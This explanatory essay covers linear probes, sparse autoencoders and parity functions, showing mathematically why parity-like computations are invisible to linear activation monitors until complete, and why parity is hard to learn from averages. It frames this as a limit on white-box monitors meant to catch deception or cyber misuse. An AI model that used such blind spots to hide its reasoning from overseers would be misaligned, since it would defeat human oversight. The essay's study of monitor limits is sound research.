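# Computations that sparse linear features cannot expose, and what that means for oversight

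## How features are read out of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a score to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. To produce these scores, it computes a very large number of intermediate values. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those values represent, and AI developers have started to use their methods for safety. A white-box monitor checks the intermediate values as well as the model's text to try to detect deception, or help with a cyberattack, that the text alone might not reveal.

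Most of these methods look for features, which are directions in the model's internal state that each represent one property, with only a few active at a time. Language models seem to represent many properties this way. But some computations produce no features to find until they are complete. The clearest example is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. How much this matters for oversight depends on how models store information and how the methods extract it.

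### From text to token scores

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each, the token's embedding. A stack of layers then revises these lists. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms that much later work has kept. Each token position has a running total, called the residual stream, which is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Attention layers copy information from one position to another. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, plain networks of artificial neurons) process each position on its own. Both kinds of layer multiply the stream by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function to the result, and multiply by another matrix before adding the output back to the stream.

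An activation, written h, is the list of numbers that the model holds at one layer for one position. It has d entries, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. You can picture h as an arrow in a space with d dimensions.

After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding converts h into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own vector u, and its score is the inner product u · h, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

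A single entry of h usually means little, because rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The architecture therefore gives individual entries no special status over combinations of entries. If the stream has meaningful parts, directions are the natural candidates.

### Properties as directions

The linear representation hypothesis has two parts. A property such as "this text is about tennis" lies along one direction in activation space, and the distance h extends along it tracks how strongly the property holds. And h as a whole is a sum of such pieces, nearly all of them zero for any given input:

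h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here aᵢ is the direction for feature i, zᵢ is its strength on this input, and m is the number of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal to the Wimbledon title. We would expect zᵢ to be nonzero for tennis, each player, a championship match, England and a lopsided result, and zero for almost every other feature. A feature can be a complicated function of the input. For example, whether a headline describes a decisive victory is a very nonlinear function of its words. The hypothesis is only that the result, once the model has computed it, enters h by addition.

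People disagree about how much of a model works this way, partly because they mean different things by the linear representation hypothesis. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak version, that networks represent some features as directions, from a strong version, that they represent all features this way. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version, but hardly anything could refute the weak one. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for every claim to be tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset.

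An experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues, which the survey recounts, shows why the choice of feature matters. They used linear classifiers to try to read the board from the activations of a small GPT that had learnt from records of Othello games. Classifiers for "black stone or white stone" were only 62–75% accurate, which made the representation look nonlinear. Classifiers for "my stone or your stone" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers, which showed that the model did represent the board linearly, but by whose stones they were rather than by colour.

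It is less clear why models represent features linearly. Theorists have derived linear structure from the softmax step, but as Lee and colleagues point out, that derivation covers only the final layer, and experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

A model also needs far more features than it has dimensions. If every feature required a direction perpendicular to all the others, d dimensions would hold only d features. Models get around this limit through superposition, which stores extra features along slightly overlapping directions and works as long as few features are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important,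 at right angles to each other. It stored more than two when the features were mostly inactive, with some interference between them.

The five directions each have length 1 and point from the origin to the corners of a regular pentagon, so neighbours are 72 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, h equals that feature's direction. The inner product of h with each direction is then 1 for the active feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, even though those four features are off. A cut-off at 0.5 still picks out the active feature. The leakage is severe here because five directions share only two dimensions. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions whose inner products with one another are close to zero.

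### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe detects one property from a model's activations. To train one, researchers collect activation vectors h from texts with and without the property, then fit a vector w and an offset b so that w · h + b is positive when the property is present and negative otherwise. A monitor computes this number at each token as the model writes, and raises an alarm when the number passes a threshold.

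Researchers first used probes to learn which layer holds which information. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how probes became safety monitors. They are attractive for this because they need little extra compute. The model computes h anyway, whereas a monitor that reads the text is another model to run. Some newer probes are nonlinear. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) replaces the usual linear readout with a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from token to token as it scores each one for harm.

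A probe finds only what its maker thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to take activations apart and rebuild them from a large dictionary of directions. In the standard form, which *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) sets out, it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss that training drives down:

Encoder: f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

Decoder: ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

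Loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f is much longer than h and mostly zeros, and its entry fᵢ is the strength of latent i. The vector dᵢ, a column of W_dec, is the direction that latent i contributes to the rebuilt activation ĥ. The loss penalises both the gap between h and ĥ and the firing of latents, and λ sets the relative weight of the two. The firing penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower that penalty just by making every fᵢ smaller and every dᵢ longer. Variants replace this penalty with a hard limit on how many latents may fire, or give ReLU a learned threshold.

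Dictionary entries are called "latents" here rather than "features" because an entry need not match anything the model itself uses, and because "feature" already has too many meanings, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents, which does not guarantee that the latents are the model's own features. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, insist on testing for that separately. A monitor that uses an SAE tracks the latents that someone has linked to, say, deception, and flags text on which they activate.

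### Stored along a direction, but out of reach

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that storing a feature along a direction does not guarantee that a linear probe can recover it. Linear representation means that the model builds h as the weighted sum above, while linear accessibility means that each feature i can be read from h with a probe vector bᵢ, such that bᵢ · h is within a small error of zᵢ on every relevant input.

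Put the sum in place of h and the reading becomes

bᵢ · h = z₁(bᵢ · a₁) + z₂(bᵢ · a₂) + … + zₘ(bᵢ · aₘ)

Every other active feature j adds to the reading of feature i in proportion to bᵢ · aⱼ. A good probe must therefore be nearly perpendicular to the storage directions of the *other* features, but it need not point along its own feature's direction. In an example from Garg and colleagues, a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), which overlap heavily. The probe (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly, because its inner product is 1 with the cat direction and 0 with the happy direction. The probe (0, 1) does the same for "happy".

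Such a fix exists for two features in two dimensions whenever their directions are not parallel, but it can fail for five. Suppose the pentagon's spokes are numbered 0 to 4 in order, and each feature is either on or off. When features 0 and 2 are on, their sum points along spoke 1 with length 0.62. Feature 1 therefore reads 0.62 even though it is off, while the two features that are on read only 0.19 each.

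No linear probe can detect feature 1 in every case without false positives. Feature 1 alone puts h on spoke 1 at length 1. Adding feature 3 or feature 4 moves h to one of two points whose midpoint is also on spoke 1, at length 0.19. A linear score that passes its threshold in all three cases must also pass it everywhere on spoke 1 between lengths 0.19 and 1. With features 0 and 2 on and feature 1 off, h falls within that range, at 0.62, so the probe wrongly detects feature 1. The sixteen combinations of at most two active features still give sixteen different activations, so a lookup table could tell them apart.

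Garg and colleagues derived general bounds on how many dimensions are needed to read out m features linearly when at most k are active at once. They found that k² log m dimensions suffice and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. If any decoding algorithm is allowed, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, by a classical result on recovering sparse signals. Doubling the number of simultaneous features therefore takes nearly four times as many dimensions with a linear decoder, compared with about twice as many with a nonlinear one. Adding an offset and a ReLU to the linear probe does not improve the scaling, so the limit also applies to a plain SAE, whose encoder computes each latent this way.

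These are worst-case figures, for a readout that must work on every possible set of k features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that if directions are drawn at random and the set of active features is fixed, on the order of k log m dimensions are enough for a linear readout to succeed with high probability. Ordinary text is probably closer to this case than to the worst case. The result is less reassuring for someone building a monitor to handle unusual inputs, because it doesn't identify the combinations of features on which the readout may fail.

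It is not settled how far the limit explains the failures of actual SAEs. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that SAEs fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. Vompa suggests that linear decoding could be the reason, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues mostly attribute the failures to the dictionary. They say that the SAEs had learnt poor directions and that a better decoder would not fix this.

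### Three ways to expose a computation

Calling a computation "visible" can mean that a linear readout can recover its result from the activations, that a dictionary has a latent for it, or that a person can say what that latent stands for. Each requirement is stricter than the one before. A latent in a plain SAE is itself a linear readout followed by a ReLU, so a probe could also track any property that a single latent tracks.

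A property that can be read linearly from a model often has no good SAE latent. For example, Lee and colleagues list refusal of harmful requests among the properties that researchers have read linearly from Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. Yet according to Sharkey and colleagues, SAEs trained on pretraining text generally had no good latent for refusal, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts did. A latent can also exist without anyone being able to name it. Smith treats linear representation and human interpretability as logically independent, so a network could work entirely in directions that match no human concept. A label that looks right is still only a hypothesis until someone has tested it on new examples and near misses.

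Passing these tests does not show that the model uses the information, since a probe can score well on something that plays no part in the output. The worry for oversight is the opposite case, in which the model uses something that no probe, latent or label picks up. In a discussion of his essay, Smith gives the example of two programs that rank chess moves. One might compute an explicit rule from the board, while the other searches ahead and perhaps contains nothing that represents a rule. A model may also have a latent for each input to a decision but none for their combination, as can happen with XOR, which is true when exactly one of two bits is on. This leaves open whether a language model could act on something that fails all three tests, and whether a monitor would miss it.

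## Parity and why a linear readout cannot see it

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and 0 if it has an even number. So 1011 has parity 1, and 1001 has parity 0. For k bits b₁, …, bₖ,

parity = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ) mod 2

where "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by 2. With two bits, parity is XOR. Flipping any single bit always flips the answer.

Theorists often write each bit as a sign instead, x = 1 − 2b, so that 0 becomes +1 and 1 becomes −1. Parity is then a product:

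χ = x₁x₂…xₖ

In plus/minus form, parity is +1 when the number of ones is even and −1 when it is odd. This form is more convenient for computing correlations, while the 0/1 form is more convenient for building circuits.

In a language model, the bits would be properties of the text, such as whether it is in French or whether it contains a question.

### Two bits are enough to defeat a linear score

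A linear score for two bits has the form f(b₁, b₂) = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + c. Its four values are f(00) = c, f(10) = w₁ + c, f(01) = w₂ + c and f(11) = w₁ + w₂ + c. Adding them in pairs gives

f(00) + f(11) = f(01) + f(10)

since both sides equal w₁ + w₂ + 2c. A detector for XOR would have to score above some threshold t on 01 and 10, and at or below t on 00 and 11. The right side would then be more than 2t and the left side at most 2t, which is impossible because they are equal.

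The same goes for a probe on a model's activations. Suppose the model stores the two bits along directions a₁ and a₂, so that h = h₀ + b₁a₁ + b₂a₂, where h₀ is everything else in the activation. Then for a fixed h₀, the probe's output is

w · h + b = (w · h₀ + b) + b₁(w · a₁) + b₂(w · a₂)

This is again a linear score in b₁ and b₂, so the proof applies however many dimensions the model has, even if a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular. The five features on the pentagon were hard to read because they were crowded into two dimensions, but a linear readout fails on XOR even without crowding. The four activations are the corners of a parallelogram, and to compute XOR, the readout would have to separate the two ends of one diagonal from the two ends of the other with a straight cut. The diagonals cross at their midpoints, so no such cut exists.

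A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right. For example, a probe that detects "at least one bit is on" is wrong only for 11.

### No partial information

With three bits, we can list every case. The table uses the plus/minus form, and the last column is the parity.

| Bits | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁x₂ | x₁x₃ | x₂x₃ | x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
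| 001 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| 010 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| 011 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 100 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| 101 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
| 110 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| 111 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − |

Every other column of signs agrees with the last one in four rows and disagrees in four, so if all eight inputs are equally likely, its correlation with the last column is exactly zero. This holds for each single bit and for the XOR of each pair. Knowing both bits in a pair doesn't help predict the parity either. For example, if the first two bits are 0 and 1, the parity is odd when the third bit is 0 and even when it is 1.

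The same argument works for any k, because the last bit still decides the answer when all the others are fixed. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) state in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* that a parity of k bits is uncorrelated with any function of k − 1 or fewer of them, assuming every combination of bits is equally likely. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that parities over two different sets of bits also have zero correlation. A guess at the relevant bits that gets nine of ten right therefore scores no better than one that gets none right, which is why parity is known as hard to learn.

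Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, adjusts each weight according to how its input correlates with the label. When the bits are uniformly random and the label is their parity, these correlations are all zero. The best fit therefore sets every weight to zero, and the trained probe outputs 50% on every input.

A linear classifier chosen purely for accuracy can beat chance because it combines all the bits. For ten bits, it could guess "odd" when at most five are on and "even" otherwise. This is right on 638 of the 1,024 inputs, or 62%, and no linear classifier does better. It works only because five, the most common count, is odd. However, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that the correlation between parity and a linear threshold with random weights typically shrinks exponentially as k grows.

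*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) tested this on images. The task was to determine whether the sum of the digits in a strip of handwritten numerals was odd or even. Linear models did nearly as well as a network with one hidden layer when the strip had one digit, but with three digits they barely beat chance, while the network reached almost 80% accuracy.

Nonlinear methods can also fail if they rely on similarity. Flipping any one bit of an input reverses its parity, so an input's closest neighbours all have the opposite parity. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) proved that standard nearest-neighbour, kernel and decision-tree methods misclassify the remaining three-bit pattern when their training labels cover the other seven. A nonlinear probe that compares new activations with labelled ones could similarly misclassify a combination of properties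 missing from its training set.

### A parity circuit built by hand

None of this makes parity hard for a network to compute. It depends only on how many bits are on, and that count is a linear function of the bits:

s = b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ

What remains is a function of one number that goes 0, 1, 0, 1, … as s goes 0, 1, 2, 3, …. A zigzag of straight lines through these points does the job, and k ReLU units are enough to draw it:

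parity = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − … ± 2 ReLU(s − k + 1)

The first unit makes the line rise. Each later unit switches on at the next whole number and reverses the slope. For three bits:

| s | ReLU(s) | ReLU(s − 1) | ReLU(s − 2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 |

Peri, Febbe and Fanelli (2026) prove in *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* that k units are enough, using a circuit of this kind, in which every unit receives the same sum and only the offsets differ. Shoshani and Shamir use k + 1 units in a network whose output has no offset. Barak and colleagues give k as the minimum. However, Peri and colleagues report that networks with just enough units to express a parity failed to learn it in training.

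The circuit fits inside one MLP layer of a transformer, so we can follow what a researcher would find at each step. Suppose the residual stream entering the layer stores the k bits along k perpendicular directions. Linear probes can read every bit perfectly, and a good dictionary has a latent for each bit. A linear probe cannot read parity, for the reasons above.

The layer's first matrix then adds up the bits and passes the sum to all k hidden units, each with its own offset. Before the ReLU, the units differ only by these constants, so they encode only the number of bits that are on. A linear probe would recover this count perfectly but would fail on parity, because even and odd counts alternate along a line and one threshold cannot separate them.

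The ReLU bends that line, which makes parity linearly readable from the hidden units, with weights 1, −2, 2 and so on. No single unit tracks parity. For three bits, for example, the second unit fires when two or three bits are on, so it fires for both even and odd counts. The second matrix applies the weights and adds the result to the residual stream along its own direction. From then on, a linear probe can read the parity without error, and an SAE can represent it with a single latent.

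A linear monitor trained on the residual stream just before this layer cannot recover the answer, but one trained a layer later can recover it fully. Neither monitor can detect the zigzag itself, because it exists only inside the MLP.

Gray saw a similar sequence in small transformers trained on the task. The two-layer models predicted the next state of a row of cells, where each cell's next value was the parity of itself and its two neighbours. After the first layer, linear probes could partly read the neighbouring bits, but their accuracy on the parity of the three bits was still at chance. After the second layer, it was 98.4%. In one of these models, a single MLP neuron in the second layer had an average activation of 1.00 when the parity was 1 and 0.00 when it was 0. Researchers have also found directions for the XOR of two features in much larger models, though the toy model in *Compressed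 Computation* (2025) needed larger readout weights for such an XOR than for a single feature.

### The price of pattern detectors

One could also try to use many dictionary latents, instead of one, to represent parity before the model has computed it. The zigzag needs only k units because they can fire on both even and odd inputs, and their contributions cancel. But people reading a dictionary want a stricter kind of latent, one that fires when the property holds and not otherwise.

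At the early layer, the activation holds only the separate bits, and a latent in a plain SAE fires wherever some linear score is above zero. Suppose a latent fires only on odd inputs. Flipping any single bit of an input on which it fires makes that input even, so every flip must lower the score. Because the score is linear, this is true only of the input with each bit set to its higher-scoring value. The latent is therefore a pattern detector that fires on one exact setting of all k bits.

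Half of the 2ᵏ patterns are odd, so covering them all takes 2ᵏ⁻¹ latents. Three bits take four latents, one each for 100, 010, 001 and 111, and Gray builds an exact three-bit circuit from these four detectors. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) describes a version for any k, with one neuron for each of the 2ᵏ patterns. The output weights are positive for patterns of one parity and negative for patterns of the other.

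For k = 10, the dictionary needs 512 latents, and each fires on 1 input in 1,024. For k = 20, it needs 524,288 latents, compared with 20 units for the zigzag.

An SAE doesn't need these pattern detectors, since ten single-bit latents can rebuild the activation exactly. The pressure towards sparsity might still produce some of them, because if each bit is on half the time, a typical ten-bit input activates five single-bit latents but only one pattern detector. They would not help a human reader much. Each would have a label such as "bits 1, 4 and 7 on, the rest off", and a reader would have to suspect parity already to notice that the 512 labels have only an odd number of on bits in common.

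### What counts as parity-like

Exact parity is probably rare in ordinary text, but the same difficulty arises more generally. We call an answer parity-like if it depends jointly on several properties and no smaller group of them helps predict it.

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, give an everyday example of parity. Some of the switches in a building control a light bulb, and flipping any one of those switches the bulb between on and off. If three switches control the bulb and you can see only two, you know nothing about whether it is lit.

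Unlike parity, many joint properties are correlated with their individual inputs. Suppose a bulb lights only when two switches are both up, which is AND. Seeing one switch down tells you the bulb is off, and seeing one up raises the chance that the bulb is on from one in four to one in two. A linear probe can also compute AND exactly by adding the two bits and setting the threshold between 1 and 2.

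The definition also depends on how often each property occurs. The absence of hints relies on uniform inputs, and most properties of text are absent most of the time. Suppose that the k bits are independent and that each, in plus/minus form, has average μ. The covariance between the parity and any one of its bits is then

μᵏ⁻¹ − μᵏ⁺¹

For two or more bits, this is zero when μ = 0, the uniform case, and also when every bit is constant. In between, a single bit gives some information about the parity. If each of ten bits is on 10% of the time, then μ = 0.8, and learning that one bit is on rather than off raises the probability of odd parity from 43% to 57%. Someone who knows nine of the ten bits can guess the parity with 90% accuracy by assuming that the last one is off. Cornacchia and Mossel point out that with enough bias, correlating each bit with the parity identifies the bits that determine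 it.

The effect is strongest when both properties are rare. If each occurs independently in 10% of texts, both occur in only 1%. A linear probe can detect whether at least one is present, which matches XOR on 99% of ordinary texts. The probe would be wrong every time both were present, so its accuracy may not carry over to other inputs. Networks that Cornacchia and Mossel trained on heavily biased bits fitted the training data perfectly but still made substantial errors when the bits were uniform.

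## Statistical query hardness: why parity is hard to learn from averages

In the k-sparse parity problem, each input consists of n random bits, and its label is the parity of k of them. A network in training has to learn which k from examples, whereas someone who builds a parity circuit by hand already knows which bits to add up. With n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 17 trillion possible sets of bits.

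A few dozen examples contain enough information to identify the right set, and a simple algorithm can find it from about a hundred. But any method that learns only from averages over the data needs an enormous number of averages. This matters for neural networks because gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all of them, adjusts a network according to averages.

### Learning from averages

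Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) model in the 1990s to design learning algorithms that tolerate errors in their data. The learner chooses a function q(x, y) of an input x and its label y, with values between −1 and 1, and receives an estimate of the average of q over all the data, but never sees an individual example. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman give the example of asking how often the first two bits are equal and the label is positive. The estimate may be any number within a tolerance t of the true average, so a guarantee about the learner has to hold even for the least helpful answers.

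With ordinary data, a learner can answer its own query to within tolerance t by averaging q over roughly 1/t² examples, so a tolerance of 0.01 requires about 10,000 examples.

Kearns proved that any class of functions efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable when a random fraction of the labels is wrong. If each label is wrong with probability η, every correlation with the labels is multiplied by 1 − 2η, and the learner can divide by this factor to correct for the noise. Blum and his co-authors point out that many learning algorithms fit the SQ model, so these algorithms can be made robust to this kind of noise.

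### Why each query rules out so few parities

Suppose the inputs are uniformly random and the label is χ_S(x), the parity of the bits in a hidden set S, written in plus/minus form. Since the label can only be +1 or −1, we can split any query into two parts:

q(x, y) = g(x) + y h(x)

where g(x) = [q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)]/2 and h(x) = [q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)]/2.

The average of g is the same for every S, so it reveals nothing about the hidden set. Everything that the query can reveal is in the other part, whose average is

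c_S = E[h(x) χ_S(x)]

Here E means the average over all inputs, so c_S is the correlation between the hidden parity and the function h. The learner chooses h, whose values lie between −1 and 1.

We now need to know how many different parities h can correlate with. The product of two different parities is itself a parity, over the bits that belong to exactly one of the two sets, so its average is zero. The product of a parity with itself is always 1. Now subtract from h its component along every parity and average the square of what remains. All the cross terms between different parities vanish, which leaves

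0 ≤ E[(h − Σ c_S χ_S)²] = E[h²] − Σ c_S²

Because h lies between −1 and 1, E[h²] is at most 1. Therefore

Σ c_S² ≤ 1

This is a form of Parseval's identity. Geometrically, the parities are perpendicular directions in a space of functions, and h is a vector of length at most 1, so it can have a large component along only a few of them.

If N of the correlations are larger than t in size, their squares add up to more than Nt², so N is less than 1/t². For every other candidate set, the average of g alone is within the tolerance, so it is a permitted answer. This answer rules out fewer than 1/t² candidates, so a learner that starts with M candidates needs about Mt² queries to narrow them down to one.

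For n = 100 and k = 10, M is 17,310,309,456,440. At a tolerance of 0.01, each query can rule out at most 10,000 candidates, so the learner needs about 1.7 billion queries. Choosing the queries at random doesn't help. A million queries can rule out at most 10 billion candidates, so if S is random, the chance that any of those queries produces a useful answer is below 0.06%.

Doing slightly better than guessing is almost as hard. A prediction rule is also a function with values between −1 and 1, so it can have a correlation above 0.01 with at most 10,000 parities. The learner cannot guarantee even 50.5% accuracy until it has narrowed the candidates to about 10,000.

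A finer tolerance reduces the number of queries needed, but each query then requires more data. At a tolerance of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the bound would allow a single query, but the learner would have to average over about 17 trillion examples to answer it. In general, the number of queries times the number of examples per query must be at least about M, which is also the number of checks needed to try every candidate in turn.

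The same argument works for other classes of functions. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) surveys the theory, which rests on the SQ dimension of a class. This is the largest number d such that the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are at most 1/d. Blum, Furst and colleagues proved in 1994 that learning a class with SQ dimension d takes at least (dt² − 1)/2 queries. In our example, this formula gives about 0.87 billion queries, roughly half the direct count.

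The set of all parities on n bits has an SQ dimension of 2ⁿ, the highest possible for Boolean functions on n bits. Parities also make some more familiar classes hard to learn. Reyzin explains that decision trees, for example, are not efficiently learnable in general from statistical queries, because a tree with about n nodes can compute the parity of log n bits.

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman showed that queries about several examples at once do little to avoid the bound. One such query is how often two random examples have the same label and an even number of ones in common. Allowing queries about groups of up to about log n examples does not make any new class learnable, even if "learnable" only means slightly better than chance.

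### Solving for the hidden bits

Parity is hard to learn from averages even though a few dozen random examples contain enough information to identify the correct set almost certainly. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 44 examples, about one of the 17 trillion candidates remains, and after 54 the chance that any wrong set still fits is less than one in a thousand.

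There is also a fast way to find the answer. In the 0/1 form, the label is a sum of unknown bits modulo 2, so every example is a linear equation, and Gaussian elimination can solve the equations exactly. Take three bits and three labelled examples:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| 110 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 |
| 111 | 0 |

Adding the first and third examples modulo 2 gives 001, with label 1, so the third bit is in the hidden set. Adding 001 to the second example gives 010, with label 0, so the second bit is not in the set. Adding 010 to the first example gives 100, with label 1, so the first bit is in the set. The hidden set therefore contains the first and third bits.

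With 100 bits, 110 random examples are enough to determine the set more than 99.9% of the time. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) estimates that solving m such equations in d unknowns takes on the order of md² steps, which is about a million here. A laptop can do this in a fraction of a second, and it takes no longer when k is 50 than when k is 10.

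Gaussian elimination isn't subject to the SQ bound because it works on individual examples. It uses the label of each specific input, and adds chosen examples together so that all but one of the unknowns cancel. An average over thousands of examples doesn't preserve which input had which label.

### When some of the labels are wrong

Working with individual examples makes Gaussian elimination fragile. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman calculate that the sum of s labels is then correct with probability

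1/2 + (1 − 2η)ˢ/2

If 10% of labels are wrong, the sum of two labels is right 82% of the time, and the sum of ten is right 55% of the time. Solving for one bit out of 100 typically means adding about 50 examples, and the sum of their labels is right 50.0007% of the time.

Finding the hidden set from such data is the problem of learning parity with noise (LPN). One algorithm beats brute force by keeping its sums of examples short. It collects far more examples than it strictly needs and sorts them by their values on a block of bits. Adding two examples that agree on a block turns that block into zeros. The algorithm repeats this for each block until only one is left. Each round doubles the number of original examples in a sum but clears many bits at once, so the final sums contain far fewer examples than in Gaussian elimination.

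The algorithm runs in time 2 to the power of O(n/log n), compared with 2ⁿ for trying every parity, and needs about as many examples as steps. This is only slightly better than exponential. But when the hidden set lies within the first log n · log log n bits, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, even though no SQ method can learn these parities efficiently. This settled a question about the SQ model by showing that some problems can be learned efficiently from noisy examples but not from averages alone.

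If the hidden set has only k bits, a learner can try every candidate set, which takes roughly (n/k)ᵏ steps. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise (extended abstract)* improves this to about (ηn/k)ᵏ, where η is the noise rate. Lower noise makes the search faster, but the exponent is still k.

Reyzin reports that researchers widely believe no efficient algorithm exists for LPN in general. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, June 2026) describes the problem's hardness as a foundational assumption for both symmetric-key and public-key encryption. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (August 2026) uses the same assumption to prove that another learning problem is hard.

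In October 2026, OpenAI's model refuted another hardness assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which conjectures that the satisfiability problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. The refutation gives subexponential algorithms, which are slightly faster than exponential, for a range of other problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover and independent set among them. Noisy parity already had a subexponential algorithm, from Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, and the refutation does not affect the belief that LPN has no *polynomial-time* algorithm. The new method also has no practical effects yet. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

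Learning with errors (LWE) is a close relative of LPN. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) describes it as the same kind of noisy linear system with arithmetic modulo a larger number q. In November 2026, Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm that attacks some versions of LWE with extra algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no improved attack on mainstream systems without that structure. Plain LPN also lacks it.

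None of these results provides an efficient algorithm for LPN, so researchers still believe it is hard. The SQ lower bound, by contrast, follows from the Parseval argument without any unproven assumption, so no new algorithm could overturn it.

### When gradient descent learns only from averages

Gradient descent adjusts every weight of a network in proportion to the derivative of the average loss. Let f(x) be the network's output and let the loss on one example be (f(x) − y)²/2. The derivative of the average loss with respect to a weight w is then

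E[f(x) · ∂f/∂w] − E[y · ∂f/∂w]

The first average doesn't involve the labels. The second is the correlation between the labels and the function ∂f/∂w, so it is a statistical query. Each training step obtains one such average for every weight.

The Parseval bound implies that if ∂f/∂w lies between −1 and 1 and the set S is random, the typical size of the second term is at most 1/√M, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for a hidden parity of ten bits out of 100. Estimating each average from a batch of 10,000 examples gives a random error of around 0.01, about 40,000 times larger, so the weights move almost exactly as they would if the labels were coin flips.

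A network with a billion weights gets a billion averages per step, so it would reach our figure of 1.7 billion queries in two steps. But these averages overlap heavily, and they aren't designed to test different parities. The required number of queries also grows quickly with k. At the same tolerance, 20 hidden bits out of 100 would take at least 5.4 × 10¹⁶ queries, and 50 would take about 10²⁵.

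Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved a limit of this kind directly for neural networks. They considered gradient descent with large batches and some random noise in each gradient, and derived a lower bound on the error rate after training:

error ≥ 1/2 − (J/σ)(1/m + C)^(1/4)

Here m is the batch size, and σ is the amount of noise. J is the sum of the sizes of the gradients the network would receive if its labels were random. C is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from the class. For parities of k bits out of n, C is one divided by the number of possible k-bit sets. If the batch is very large and C is very small, the last bracket is close to zero, and the error stays near 50%, whatever the architecture or starting weights. Under these conditions, a polynomial number of steps is enough to learn a random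 k-bit parity only if k stays constant as n grows.

With a batch of one example, m = 1 and the bound no longer rules anything out. Abbe and Sandon showed that, with a specially designed network and starting weights, stochastic gradient descent on single examples can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. The starting weights don't depend on which parity is hidden. Training can succeed because each gradient depends on the details of a single example, so the updates can carry out the steps of another learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination.

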